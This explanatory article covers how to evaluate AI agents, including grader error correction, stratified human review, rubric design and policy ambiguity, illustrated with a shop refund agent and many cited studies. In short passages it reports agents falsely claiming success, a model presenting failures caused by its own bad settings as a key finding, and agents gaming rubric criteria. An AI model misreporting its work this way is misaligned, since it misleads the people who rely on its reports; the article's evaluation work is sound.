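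But if the labels come from last month and the 90% is this month's figure, the rise may be a real improvement. Full correction would then understate it, because with this grader the true pass rate has to rise by 2.84 points to raise the grader's pass rate by one. Lee and colleagues favour error-rate correction because it remains unbiased when the share of good work changes between the labelled set and the new one, while prediction-powered inference can become biased.

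That advantage disappears if the grader's error rates change too. Suppose the new version of the shop's agent writes more persuasive apologies, and the grader now passes 70% of bad episodes instead of 63.3%. A pass rate of 90% then means a true rate of (0.90 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70 − 0.014), which is 70%. The agent hasn't improved, but the formula with last month's error rates would show a gain of almost six points.

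Fiedler found much larger errors in a comparison of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, so using one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 points with one grader and 21.8 with the other. Neither 95% interval included zero. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the formula's denominator for each model, because a smaller denominator magnifies any mismatch in the error rates more. For Gemma 3, it was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other.

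Error-rate correction is safer with an accurate grader. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the similar ones and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. The correction therefore divided by 0.84 (the sum of the two rates minus 1), which magnified errors by only about a fifth. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and acknowledged that this assumes the rates are the same across all of them.

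At the other extreme, the method can't work if a check passes everything, because its false pass rate is then 100% and the denominator is zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 defects. One analyst did most of the human review, but even a few confirmed defects would show that this gate's pass rate contained no information about quality.

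Strata or PPI++ are the better choice for most teams that can label a fresh random sample. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found PPI++ more precise than error-rate correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

### How much does correction add to score strata?

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on four datasets that people had already labelled in full. Three record which of two answers people preferred: AlpacaFarm with 648 pairs, HelpSteer3 with 2,017 and Chatbot Arena with 2,870. Two model graders, from the Mistral and Qwen families, scored every pair in both orders, because graders sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and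 the automatic scores came from an existing tool, AutoAIS.

The researchers hid the human labels and let each method reveal a limited number, in most tests a quarter of the total. They repeated the draws and measured each method's accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between its estimate and the true average. The baseline split each natural group, such as a task category, into ten strata by score, drew labels in proportion to each stratum's size, and estimated the average with the stratified mean of those labels. To test the two uses of scores separately, the researchers compared different corrections on identical samples, and compared different ways of dividing the labels while keeping the estimator fixed.

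Grouping items by automatic score reduced the error. Without this grouping, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one AttributedQA system. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random before forming the groups.

Adding a correction to the ten strata helped little. The best possible linear correction reduced the error by a further 1.00% to 5.27%, but the researchers chose its coefficients using all the human labels, which a real team wouldn't have. When they fitted a stabilised correction to the sampled labels alone, the error rose by 0.1% to 0.5% on the preference data and changed by between −2.5% and +0.4% on AttributedQA. Without score strata, corrections reduced the error on the preference data by roughly 4% to 38%. Strata and correction evidently use much the same information, as in the shop's two-stratum example,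 where they gave identical answers.

Using more strata can increase the error. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, splitting each of four task groups into ten strata left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Splitting each group into five strata gave a lower error with the Qwen grader.

#### Reading less where the grader is confident

Reading fewer of the episodes that the grader is sure about may save reviews, but it doesn't reliably reduce error. Liu and colleagues tried this with Neyman allocation, using the scores to predict how much human verdicts would vary in each stratum. The error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, and the change across all 19 ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

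The best result came from a system whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation in the human verdicts, so labels there were wasted. In the worst case, AutoAIS gave answers in the top stratum a near-certain chance of being good, but people approved only 77% of them. The plan cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, even though the scores concealed the most disagreement there. Overconfident scores seem to be the main danger. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while making them more moderate reduced it in 20.

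Episodes like the cracked kettle end up in the shop's top stratum because the grader approves them with confidence. The shop shouldn't cut reviews there unless earlier human labels show that this confidence is justified.

A pilot can show where people and the grader disagree before the team assigns the rest of its reviews. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the labels for a pilot and allocated the rest based on the results. The most successful version averaged this allocation with one based on scores alone. It had lower error than the scores-only allocation for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but in only one of the eight preference configurations.

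Its nominal 95% intervals also contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. This is partly because the pilot's results help determine how much they count. If a pilot happens to find no failures in a stratum, the plan sends few further reviews there, so the pilot's results make up most of that stratum's average. Small samples also often make the interval too narrow. A company that must show that its pass rate exceeds a contractual minimum would do better to fix its plan in advance.

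#### Better averages can give worse rankings

A method that estimates each agent version's pass rate more accurately may still be worse at identifying the best version. With 250 labels per system, dividing labels by predicted variation gave a lower error than the proportional plan for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but it identified the best system in 97.21% of trials, compared with 99.07% for the proportional plan. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system in 14.21% of trials, compared with 10.10% for the proportional plan.

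Rankings depend on differences between estimates. For systems A and B,

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_A - \hat{\theta}_B) = \text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_A) + \text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat{\theta}_A, \hat{\theta}_B)$$

Because of the last term, judging both systems on the same questions cancels part of the error, as with the shop's fixed comparison set. The unequal plan reduced this cancellation, and this reduction accounts for about 80% of the increase in error across all pairs of systems. For comparisons between the winner and its two closest rivals, larger errors in the individual estimates contributed more than the reduced cancellation.

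Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional sample from five to ten score strata and using the plain stratified mean of the human labels. This seems sensible for agents too, although none of their datasets contains agent transcripts. Most of their tests also labelled 25% of the items, far more than a shop could afford, whereas reading 200 of 10,000 episodes covers only 2%. Small budgets probably favour simple methods even more, because there is less data for learning a correction or an allocation plan. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen grader, the gain from unequal allocation fell from 7.13% to 2.57% when the researchers labelled only 5% of the items.

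### How many reviews can a grader save?

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a formula for planning the number of reviews. Suppose a team would need $n^*$ human reviews without a grader. It now has automatic scores for $N$ episodes, and $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the scores and the human verdicts. This is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the scores can predict. The team can measure that share on all $N$ episodes but needs people for the rest, so $n$ reviews give the same precision as $n^*$ when

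$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{\rho^2}{N} + \frac{1-\rho^2}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

In the paper's example, a team would need 200 human reviews without automatic scores. With 2,000 automatic scores and a $\rho^2$ of 0.7, it needs only 65. Adding more scores can't reduce the number of reviews below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is $200 \times 0.3 = 60$ here.

For the shop, with 10,000 graded episodes and a target precision equal to 200 reviews, the formula gives:

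| $\rho^2$ | Reviews needed | Hours saved at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 181 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 151 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 121 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 46 |

The grader in the shop's sample agrees with reviewers on 80% of episodes, but its $\rho^2$ is about 0.25, so it saves about a quarter of the reviews.

Even a grader too weak to replace human reviewers can reduce the number of reviews they need to do. If a team would need 100 reviews without a grader, one with a $\rho^2$ of 0.1 (a correlation of only about 0.32) reduces that number to 95 with 200 automatic scores and to about 92 with 400.

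Arawjo is more sceptical of weak graders. In theory, a $\rho^2$ of 0.2 makes each human label worth up to 1.25 labels, but in the least favourable of Arawjo's simulations the gain was only 6%. Arawjo advises against using a grader with a $\rho^2$ below 0.2 and suggests aiming for at least 0.4, where a label is worth about 1.5. This is good advice for a team that has to build and run a grader just for the estimate. If the shop already grades every episode, sorting them by score takes almost no extra work and doesn't require an estimate of $b$, so even a small reduction in human reviews is worthwhile.

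Overestimating $\rho^2$ is a more serious mistake. If the shop plans for 0.7 and reads 61 transcripts, but the real figure is 0.4, its estimate will only be as precise as one from about 101 ordinary reviews. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends planning with a deliberately low value, since small or unrepresentative pilots can make a grader look better than it is. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, however good the grader, and the accompanying software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

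The grader may also be more reliable on some kinds of episode than on others. In another example from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, two groups of 500 items have a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 and 0.3. The smallest plan that matches the precision of 200 ordinary reviews takes 33 items from the first group, where the grader predicts well, and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. A plan that took 150 from the first group and 45 from the second would need 195 reviews for the same precision. The 94-review plan relies on the grader's measured agreement with people, whereas the plans that failed on AttributedQA relied on the grader's own confidence.

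Even when an automatic grader agrees closely with human raters, a human sample is still needed because comparisons of raw scores can mislead. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which most researchers would consider excellent. Tests on its raw verdicts still showed a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A grader that consistently favors one system, for instance because that system's answers are longer, can produce a difference even if it judges most items correctly.

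### Should people read what the grader is unsure about?

*Large Language Model Hacking* compared three ways of choosing items for human labelling: random selection, low-confidence sampling, and active sampling, in which a second program predicts the model's errors and updates its predictions after each batch of labels. Across 37 social science labelling tasks and 18 language models, the choice of method made very little difference for a fixed number of human labels. This may be partly because the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

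How researchers used the human labels mattered far more. The study tested whether they would reach the right conclusion about differences between groups of texts, such as two parties' manifestos. With only 100 human labels, they would report a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected model labels for all the remaining texts raised this to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections brought the false positives back down, but increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

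These results concern group differences rather than pass rates, and the models were of the GPT-4o generation. Newer graders' confidence may better predict their errors. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated averages. On AttributedQA, the active method RobustASI beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat plain stratification by score for only four. It also exceeded its planned number of labels in about 48% of runs, which would be awkward for a team with fixed reviewing hours.

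*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume the team fixes its sampling plan before it sees any verdicts. A team that uses active sampling to choose each batch after seeing the last one's verdicts needs a method designed for batches chosen this way.

In the shop's weekly plan, uncertain episodes therefore belong in the targeted batch. The shop can make its random batch more informative by ranking the week's episodes by score, splitting the list into five equal groups, and drawing eight episodes at random from each. Reviewers still read 40 transcripts, and the plain average of their verdicts is still an unbiased estimate of the week's pass rate.

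## How should a rubric measure usefulness?

A pass rate means little unless reviewers agree on what deserves a pass. They can easily agree on some criteria, such as whether a shop refunded $84, because anyone can look up the answer. Usefulness is harder to judge because it depends on what the customer needed, and two careful reviewers can easily disagree if the rubric only requires "a helpful reply".

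### Correct, complete, usable and preferred

Work is correct if its statements and actions are right, and complete if it covers everything the person asked for. It is usable if the person can act on it without repairing it first, and preferred if somebody would choose it over an alternative. None of these guarantees the others. Suppose an agent prepares a shop's budget in a spreadsheet and gets every total right, but enters them as plain numbers instead of formulas. The budget is correct and complete but not usable, because somebody has to rebuild it before the manager can change a price and see the effect. A reviewer would still prefer it to a budget with wrong totals, even though neither is usable.

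Companies draw similar distinctions. Anthropic reports that Descript built the tests for its video-editing agent around three demands: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". Keeping these demands separate also shows a team what to fix. For example, when Scale AI tested agents on real freelance projects, it found that 45.6% of failed submissions fell below a standard that a client would accept, while 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

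### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Open-source software projects offer good evidence on the gap between correct and usable work, because they have both automatic tests and maintainers who decide which changes to merge. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from such projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the patch passes if the project's tests succeed.

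For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

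The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best score a patch writer could expect from these reviewers, so it divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) below it afterward. The unadjusted figures imply that maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the agent patches that passed the tests.

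Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, or did not fix the issue despite passing every test. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many failures were now due only to poor code quality rather than failed tests. A team would have missed that progress by tracking only the acceptance rate, and overstated it by tracking only the tests.

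Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that developers write a project's tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at the 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue.

METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers would wrongly reject good agent patches as often as they rejected human ones. But maintainers may have recognised some human patches, or applied stricter standards than the project had when it merged them. Compared with ordinary work, the review favoured agents by ignoring missing tests, but put them at a disadvantage by allowing only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems.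 The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so its acceptance rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The evidence that the gap was growing is also weak. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but among models that were the best of their time the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The issues were also small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study. In that study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks and found that the agent often wrote working code that nobody could merge as it stood. The later study is stronger because it had more tasks, real maintainers and a human baseline, but larger jobs probably give agents more chances to write code that passes its tests and still needs repair.

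### Pass or fail, scales and checklists

A pass-or-fail verdict requires reviewers to agree on only one boundary, set by a question such as "Would you merge this?" or "Would this customer have to write again?" *AI Evals* recommends it over ratings from 1 to 5. However, it treats a near miss the same as a disaster. METR's maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them reached at least 80%, so many of the rejected ones needed only small changes. A team can recover much of this information with little extra work if reviewers choose a reason from a short list whenever they fail an episode.

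Scales capture finer differences in quality, but only if all reviewers interpret the numbers the same way. An anchored scale attaches a description to each number. For the refund agent, 1 could mean that the customer is worse off than before, 2 that the customer must write again, 3 that the problem is solved but the customer has extra work, and 4 that the problem is solved and nothing remains to be done. Reviewers will usually agree on the ends of such a scale and disagree more about neighbouring numbers, so the anchors should describe what happened and avoid words like "good" and "excellent".

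Averages of scale ratings are hard to interpret. The average is 2.5 whether half the customers get a 1 and half get a 4, or half get a 2 and half get a 3, but only customers who get a 1 are worse off than before. Reporting the share of episodes at each level is better.

A weighted checklist splits the judgement into many small yes-or-no questions and assigns points to each. Reviewers can answer most of these more consistently than one broad question, and the team can see which items fail. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of language models in health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations in seven themes, and physicians wrote the criteria for judging the answers. The criteria fall under five broad axes of quality. Each criterion adds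 points for something the answer should contain or subtracts points for something it shouldn't, and the score is the total divided by the points available.

The survey also shows that such a total can hide weaknesses. Leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. HealthBench's 1,000-conversation "Hard" subset helps expose these weaknesses. But in any scheme that adds up points, an answer can lose points for a dangerous omission and earn them back with clear explanations. The weights can also look more exact than they are. Physicians may agree that advice to call an ambulance matters more than plain language, but hardly anyone could show that it matters three times as much.

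### Side-by-side comparison

In a side-by-side comparison, a reviewer sees two pieces of work for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reviewers don't need to remember a fixed standard from one task to the next, which makes this format attractive for reports, designs and other work with many good solutions. But the verdict doesn't show whether either piece is good enough to use.

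*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reduced this problem by comparing models' work with that of experienced professionals. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. The main results come from a public set of 220 tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model made three attempts at each task and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The work of the best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, was rated better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

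The experts' explanations gave much of the detail that a bare preference leaves out. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then wrote a prompt that made the model check its files as images before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points. Once people had described the problems, some of the gap between correct and usable work was easy to close.

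The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The experts also agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so one expert's verdict on one task is weak evidence.

OpenAI also trained an automatic grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. That gap is more significant than it looks if wins and losses were about equally common and ties were rare, because chance alone would then produce 50% agreement, putting the grader 16 points above chance and the experts 21. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and their grader doesn't provide results for every task.

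Later variants of GDPval, including GDPval-AA, which had reached version 2.1 by October 2026, rely on model graders. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of how to train agents for professional work, reproduces a grading prompt for GDPval-AA that covers correctness, completeness, usability, professional quality and faithfulness to the requested deliverables. The grader must inspect each submission independently before comparing them and cite specific evidence for each decisive difference. The results become Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn wins and losses into a single number. Two of the study's own models scored 1612 and 1565. On the usual Elo scale, that 47-point gap means the first would win about 57% of their comparisons, but the ratings don't measure how many of either model's documents a client could use.

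Model graders can also agree with one another without being right. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models compared agents' work on GDPval tasks with an expert's, and each pair of models gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. Human experts agreed slightly less often in the original GDPval study, but the models may share preferences that professionals don't have.

### Failures that other points can't offset

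A rubric's format can determine which version of an agent looks better. Suppose a shop tests two versions on the same 100 requests with a ten-point checklist. Version A scores eight on every request because it never says when the refund will arrive, so customers have to write again. Version B scores ten on 70 requests and three on the other 30, where it refunds the wrong customer.

| | Version A | Version B |
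|---|---|---|
| Average checklist score | 80% | 79% |
| Episodes the customer can rely on without writing again | 0% | 70% |
| Side-by-side wins | 30% | 70% |
| Refunds to the wrong customer | 0% | 30% |

Version A scores slightly higher on the checklist, but Version B does much better on usable episodes and in side-by-side comparisons. A sensible team would release neither, because A's replies need one more sentence and B is too dangerous to use until someone finds out why it pays the wrong people.

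A critical criterion is one that an episode must meet to pass, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic describes three ways to combine graders: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a requirement that the episode pass every grader, and a hybrid of the two. In the hybrid, an episode that refunded the wrong person would fail, and the weighted total would decide the result only if the episode met every critical criterion.

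Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, applied a strict version of this rule to 322 jobs that people had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. Upwork counted a job as complete only if the agent met every critical and important criterion. The test covered only fixed-price jobs with a clear scope, and criteria for open-ended work would be harder to write.

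Long lists of compulsory criteria make reviewers more likely to reject good episodes by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly fails each criterion 2% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a good episode has an 18% chance of failing at least one of 10 criteria and a 33% chance of failing at least one of 20. The critical list should therefore be short, and reviewers should be able to verify each item on it. One test for including a criterion is whether the shop would reject an otherwise perfect episode for failing it.

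Partial credit still helps show what went wrong. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which ranks agents on workflows across several business apps, publishes the share of checks each agent passes but leaves it out of the main score. In one analysis of the failures, Claude Opus had reported success in 72% of its cases, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. False reports of success belong on almost any list of critical failures, because a customer or manager who relies on one has no reason to check.

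In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, showed that work can earn a high partial score and still be far from usable. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

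*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. The models may also have met the easier criteria first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A checklist might still award points for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing up a clear result, even though the output limit caused that result.

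Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

These failures partly reflect how Epoch chose the tasks. In the October round, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail most of the remaining tasks. The results come from one employer and a small number of tasks, but they show that a model can have strong benchmark scores and a respectable rubric score and still produce work that a person needs to repair.

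### Criteria change as people read

Reviewers rarely know all their criteria before they see some outputs. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in a 2024 study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic graders. They watched nine practitioners use the tool and found that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had.

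*AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a person, as its policy requires. The policy seems reasonable, and a reviewer may need to read several conversations to realise that it frustrates customers. Even with a better model, someone would still need to read the conversations, because the missing information is about what the shop and its customers want.

Changing the criteria partway through a measurement can distort the result, though. Suppose reviewers add a rule about deadlines after reading 60 of 100 transcripts, and 10% of episodes break it. They will find about four failures in the last 40 transcripts and miss about six in the first 60. The team should number each version of the rubric, record the version used for each verdict, and recheck the first 60 transcripts against the new rule. If it is comparing two versions of the agent, it should grade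 both with the same version of the rubric.

The agent may also need new instructions. Anthropic advises making everything a grader checks clear from the task, so that an agent doesn't fail for breaking a rule it couldn't have known. A reviewer should still record that the kettle buyer had no present for Saturday, but the shop should tell the agent about deadlines before treating further failures as evidence that the model is weak.

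Standards can also change for reasons outside the rubric. METR notes that open-source maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more code. Reviewers at a shop may stop noticing a clumsy phrase after seeing it in 40 transcripts. To detect this, the team could add ten old, unmarked transcripts to each month's batch. If reviewers now pass transcripts that they failed in the spring under the same rubric, either their standards have dropped or the written criteria were too loose to begin with.

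### A short rubric for the refund agent

Here are two possible replies to the customer with the cracked kettle. The first is the kind the agent sent: "I'm so sorry about your kettle. I've refunded $84, and the money will arrive within ten working days." The second is less apologetic: "I've refunded $84, which can take up to ten working days. The same kettle is in stock, and express delivery would bring it on Friday, before the party. Shall I order it?"

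Suppose the refund went through in both episodes, and in the second the agent had looked up the stock and the delivery date. A rubric for usefulness could have two critical criteria and four others:

| Criterion | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: the database shows the right refund for the right customer and order | Met | Met |
| Critical: every statement about an action, date or stock level matches a tool result | Met | Met |
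| The agent dealt with every request the customer made | Met | Met |
| The customer knows what happens next, when, and what they have to do | Met | Met |
| The customer doesn't have to repeat information already given | Met | Met |
| If the customer gave a deadline, the agent addressed it | Not met | Met |
| Verdict | Correct but not useful | Useful |

An episode that fails either of the first two criteria is a critical failure. If it meets both but fails any other applicable criterion, it is correct but not useful. If it meets every applicable criterion, it is useful. The shop reports the share of episodes in each group and never averages the groups together. It judges policy and tone separately so that a warm apology can't offset a missing present.

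On a plain checklist, the first reply would have met five of six criteria, or 83%, and a shop with a threshold of 80% would have passed it. Reviewers also need the transcript to judge the second reply, because it would read just as well if the agent had never looked up the delivery date. That would be a critical failure, since the customer might count on a kettle that doesn't come and be worse off than with the first reply.

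The deadline criterion might have started out as "The agent took the customer's situation into account." One reviewer could pass the first reply on that wording because the agent apologised, and another could fail it because of the party. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this wording fails it. To repair it, the team can ask both reviewers which words in the transcript decided their verdict. The first points to the apology, which belongs under tone, and the second to "Saturday". A version that both can apply would be:

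> If the customer gives a date by which they need the item, the agent states whether the proposed solution will arrive in time. If it won't, the agent offers the fastest option that its tools show, or says that there is none.

Reviewers need a "not applicable" option for cases where the customer gives no deadline. If 10 of 100 customers mention a deadline and the agent mishandles five of those cases, it meets the criterion in half the cases where the criterion applies. Counting the other 90 cases as passes would raise the pass rate to 95%.

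Even the better wording can't cover every way to let a customer down, and an agent could learn to satisfy it just by adding a sentence about dates to every reply. So before looking at the criteria, reviewers should judge whether the customer would have to contact the shop again about the same problem. If the customer would, but the episode meets every criterion, the rubric is probably missing something. If the customer wouldn't, but the episode fails a criterion, that criterion may be too strict.

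## What should a rubric do when a policy has several readings?

A rubric can't settle a question about the policy that the company hasn't answered. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days if the item is "unused". A customer puts up a new $90 tent in the garden, finds it too small, packs it away dry and asks on day 12 to return it. The agent gives a full refund. One reviewer passes the episode and another fails it.

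### Three causes of disagreement

One reviewer may have missed a fact, as the reviewer who passed the episode could have done if the customer mentioned the garden only once, in the ninth message. Or one may have used a rule wrongly, for instance by applying the 14-day limit for sale items to a full-price tent. Or both may have read the ninth message and found the right clause, but one takes "unused" to mean that nobody has camped in the tent and the other that nobody has put it up.

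To find out why two reviewers disagree, the team can ask each of them which facts and which clause they relied on. If the facts differ, a reviewer missed one. If the facts match but the clauses or calculations differ, a reviewer probably misapplied a rule. If both cite the same facts and the same clause and still disagree, the wording probably permits more than one reading.

Training helps reviewers who miss facts or misapply rules, because their answers can be checked against a correct one. New reviewers can label practice episodes, compare their notes with the known answers and see what they overlooked. A form with spaces for the delivery date, the item's condition and the refund also makes them look for each one.

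Training can make reviewers agree on the meaning of "unused" too, but then the trainer has in effect written part of the returns policy. That choice affects how much stock the shop writes off and which customers it disappoints, so the person with the authority to change the policy should make it. High agreement after such training would show only that the reviewers had learned the trainer's reading. The agent would still handle returns as before, because nobody had changed its instructions.

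Some evidence supports matching the remedy to the cause. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Chen and Zhang in which extra context reduced individual raters' uncertainty and discussion reduced disagreement between raters. Using the same remedy for both problems tended to improve one and worsen the other.

### One missing citation, scored 1 and 8

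A mock bar exam in Thailand shows how much qualified people can disagree when a marking rule has a gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the same 15 essays, from five candidates who each answered three questions. Every examiner had the question, the official marking regulation and a model answer, and none saw the others' scores.

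Under the regulation, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns 0 or 1 out of 10, and one with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. The regulation doesn't cover a candidate who reaches the correct conclusion by sensible reasoning but never cites the section of law that decides the case. Three answers to a question about company directors did this.

| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
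| First answer without the citation | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second answer without the citation | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third answer without the citation | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average for the other 12 answers | 5.5 | 6.25 | 6.08 |

All three examiners accepted the conclusions as correct and knew that the citation was missing. Examiner A thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable, while B and C gave credit for reasoning that covered the same points without the section number. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for more than two raters, was 0.36 for all 15 answers and 0.73 without these three answers.

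A's low marks don't seem to come from general harshness, since A was only slightly stricter than the others on the remaining answers. But the evidence for two stable readings comes from only three answers to one question. Only one examiner took the strict reading, and no examiner marked the same answer twice.

The researchers deliberately gave the examiners no joint practice session, because it would have removed the differences they wanted to measure. A team that trains its reviewers before collecting any labels may hide gaps in its policy in the same way. It is safer to have reviewers label a first batch independently and to save their verdicts before anyone discusses them.

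The study also gave the 15 answers to 26 model graders. On the three disputed answers, 22 graders gave average scores in or near B and C's range, and three fell in between. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but no model consistently matched A's reading. The 22 included large and small models from several companies, so agreement among many model graders is poor evidence that a policy has only one reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that choosing a grader for its agreement with a panel's average favours the majority's reading. If a policy's owner prefers the minority reading, someone will have to write it into the grader's instructions, and the study didn't test whether that would be enough.

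### Forty returns with no single right answer

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from unclear clauses in Amazon's public returns policy. One clause requires most products to be in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. GPT-4.1 proposed ambiguous clauses, two experts checked them, and a smaller model wrote 500 return requests that depended on them. The researchers narrowed these to 40 tasks. In one request, a customer whom Amazon has warned about frequent returns wants to send back headphones tested for about two hours, a charger used once and an unopened laptop cover.

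A conversation can end in seven ways: a full refund, a partial refund, a refund by gift card, a refusal, a replacement, a transfer to a person, or the customer giving up. For ten of the tasks, three annotators read only the request and the policy and ticked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. Each task had three to five plausible outcomes, and the annotators disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten. The sample is small, but this is fairly direct evidence that the policy doesn't settle how these requests should end, because the annotators hadn't seen an agent's answer, which might have influenced them.

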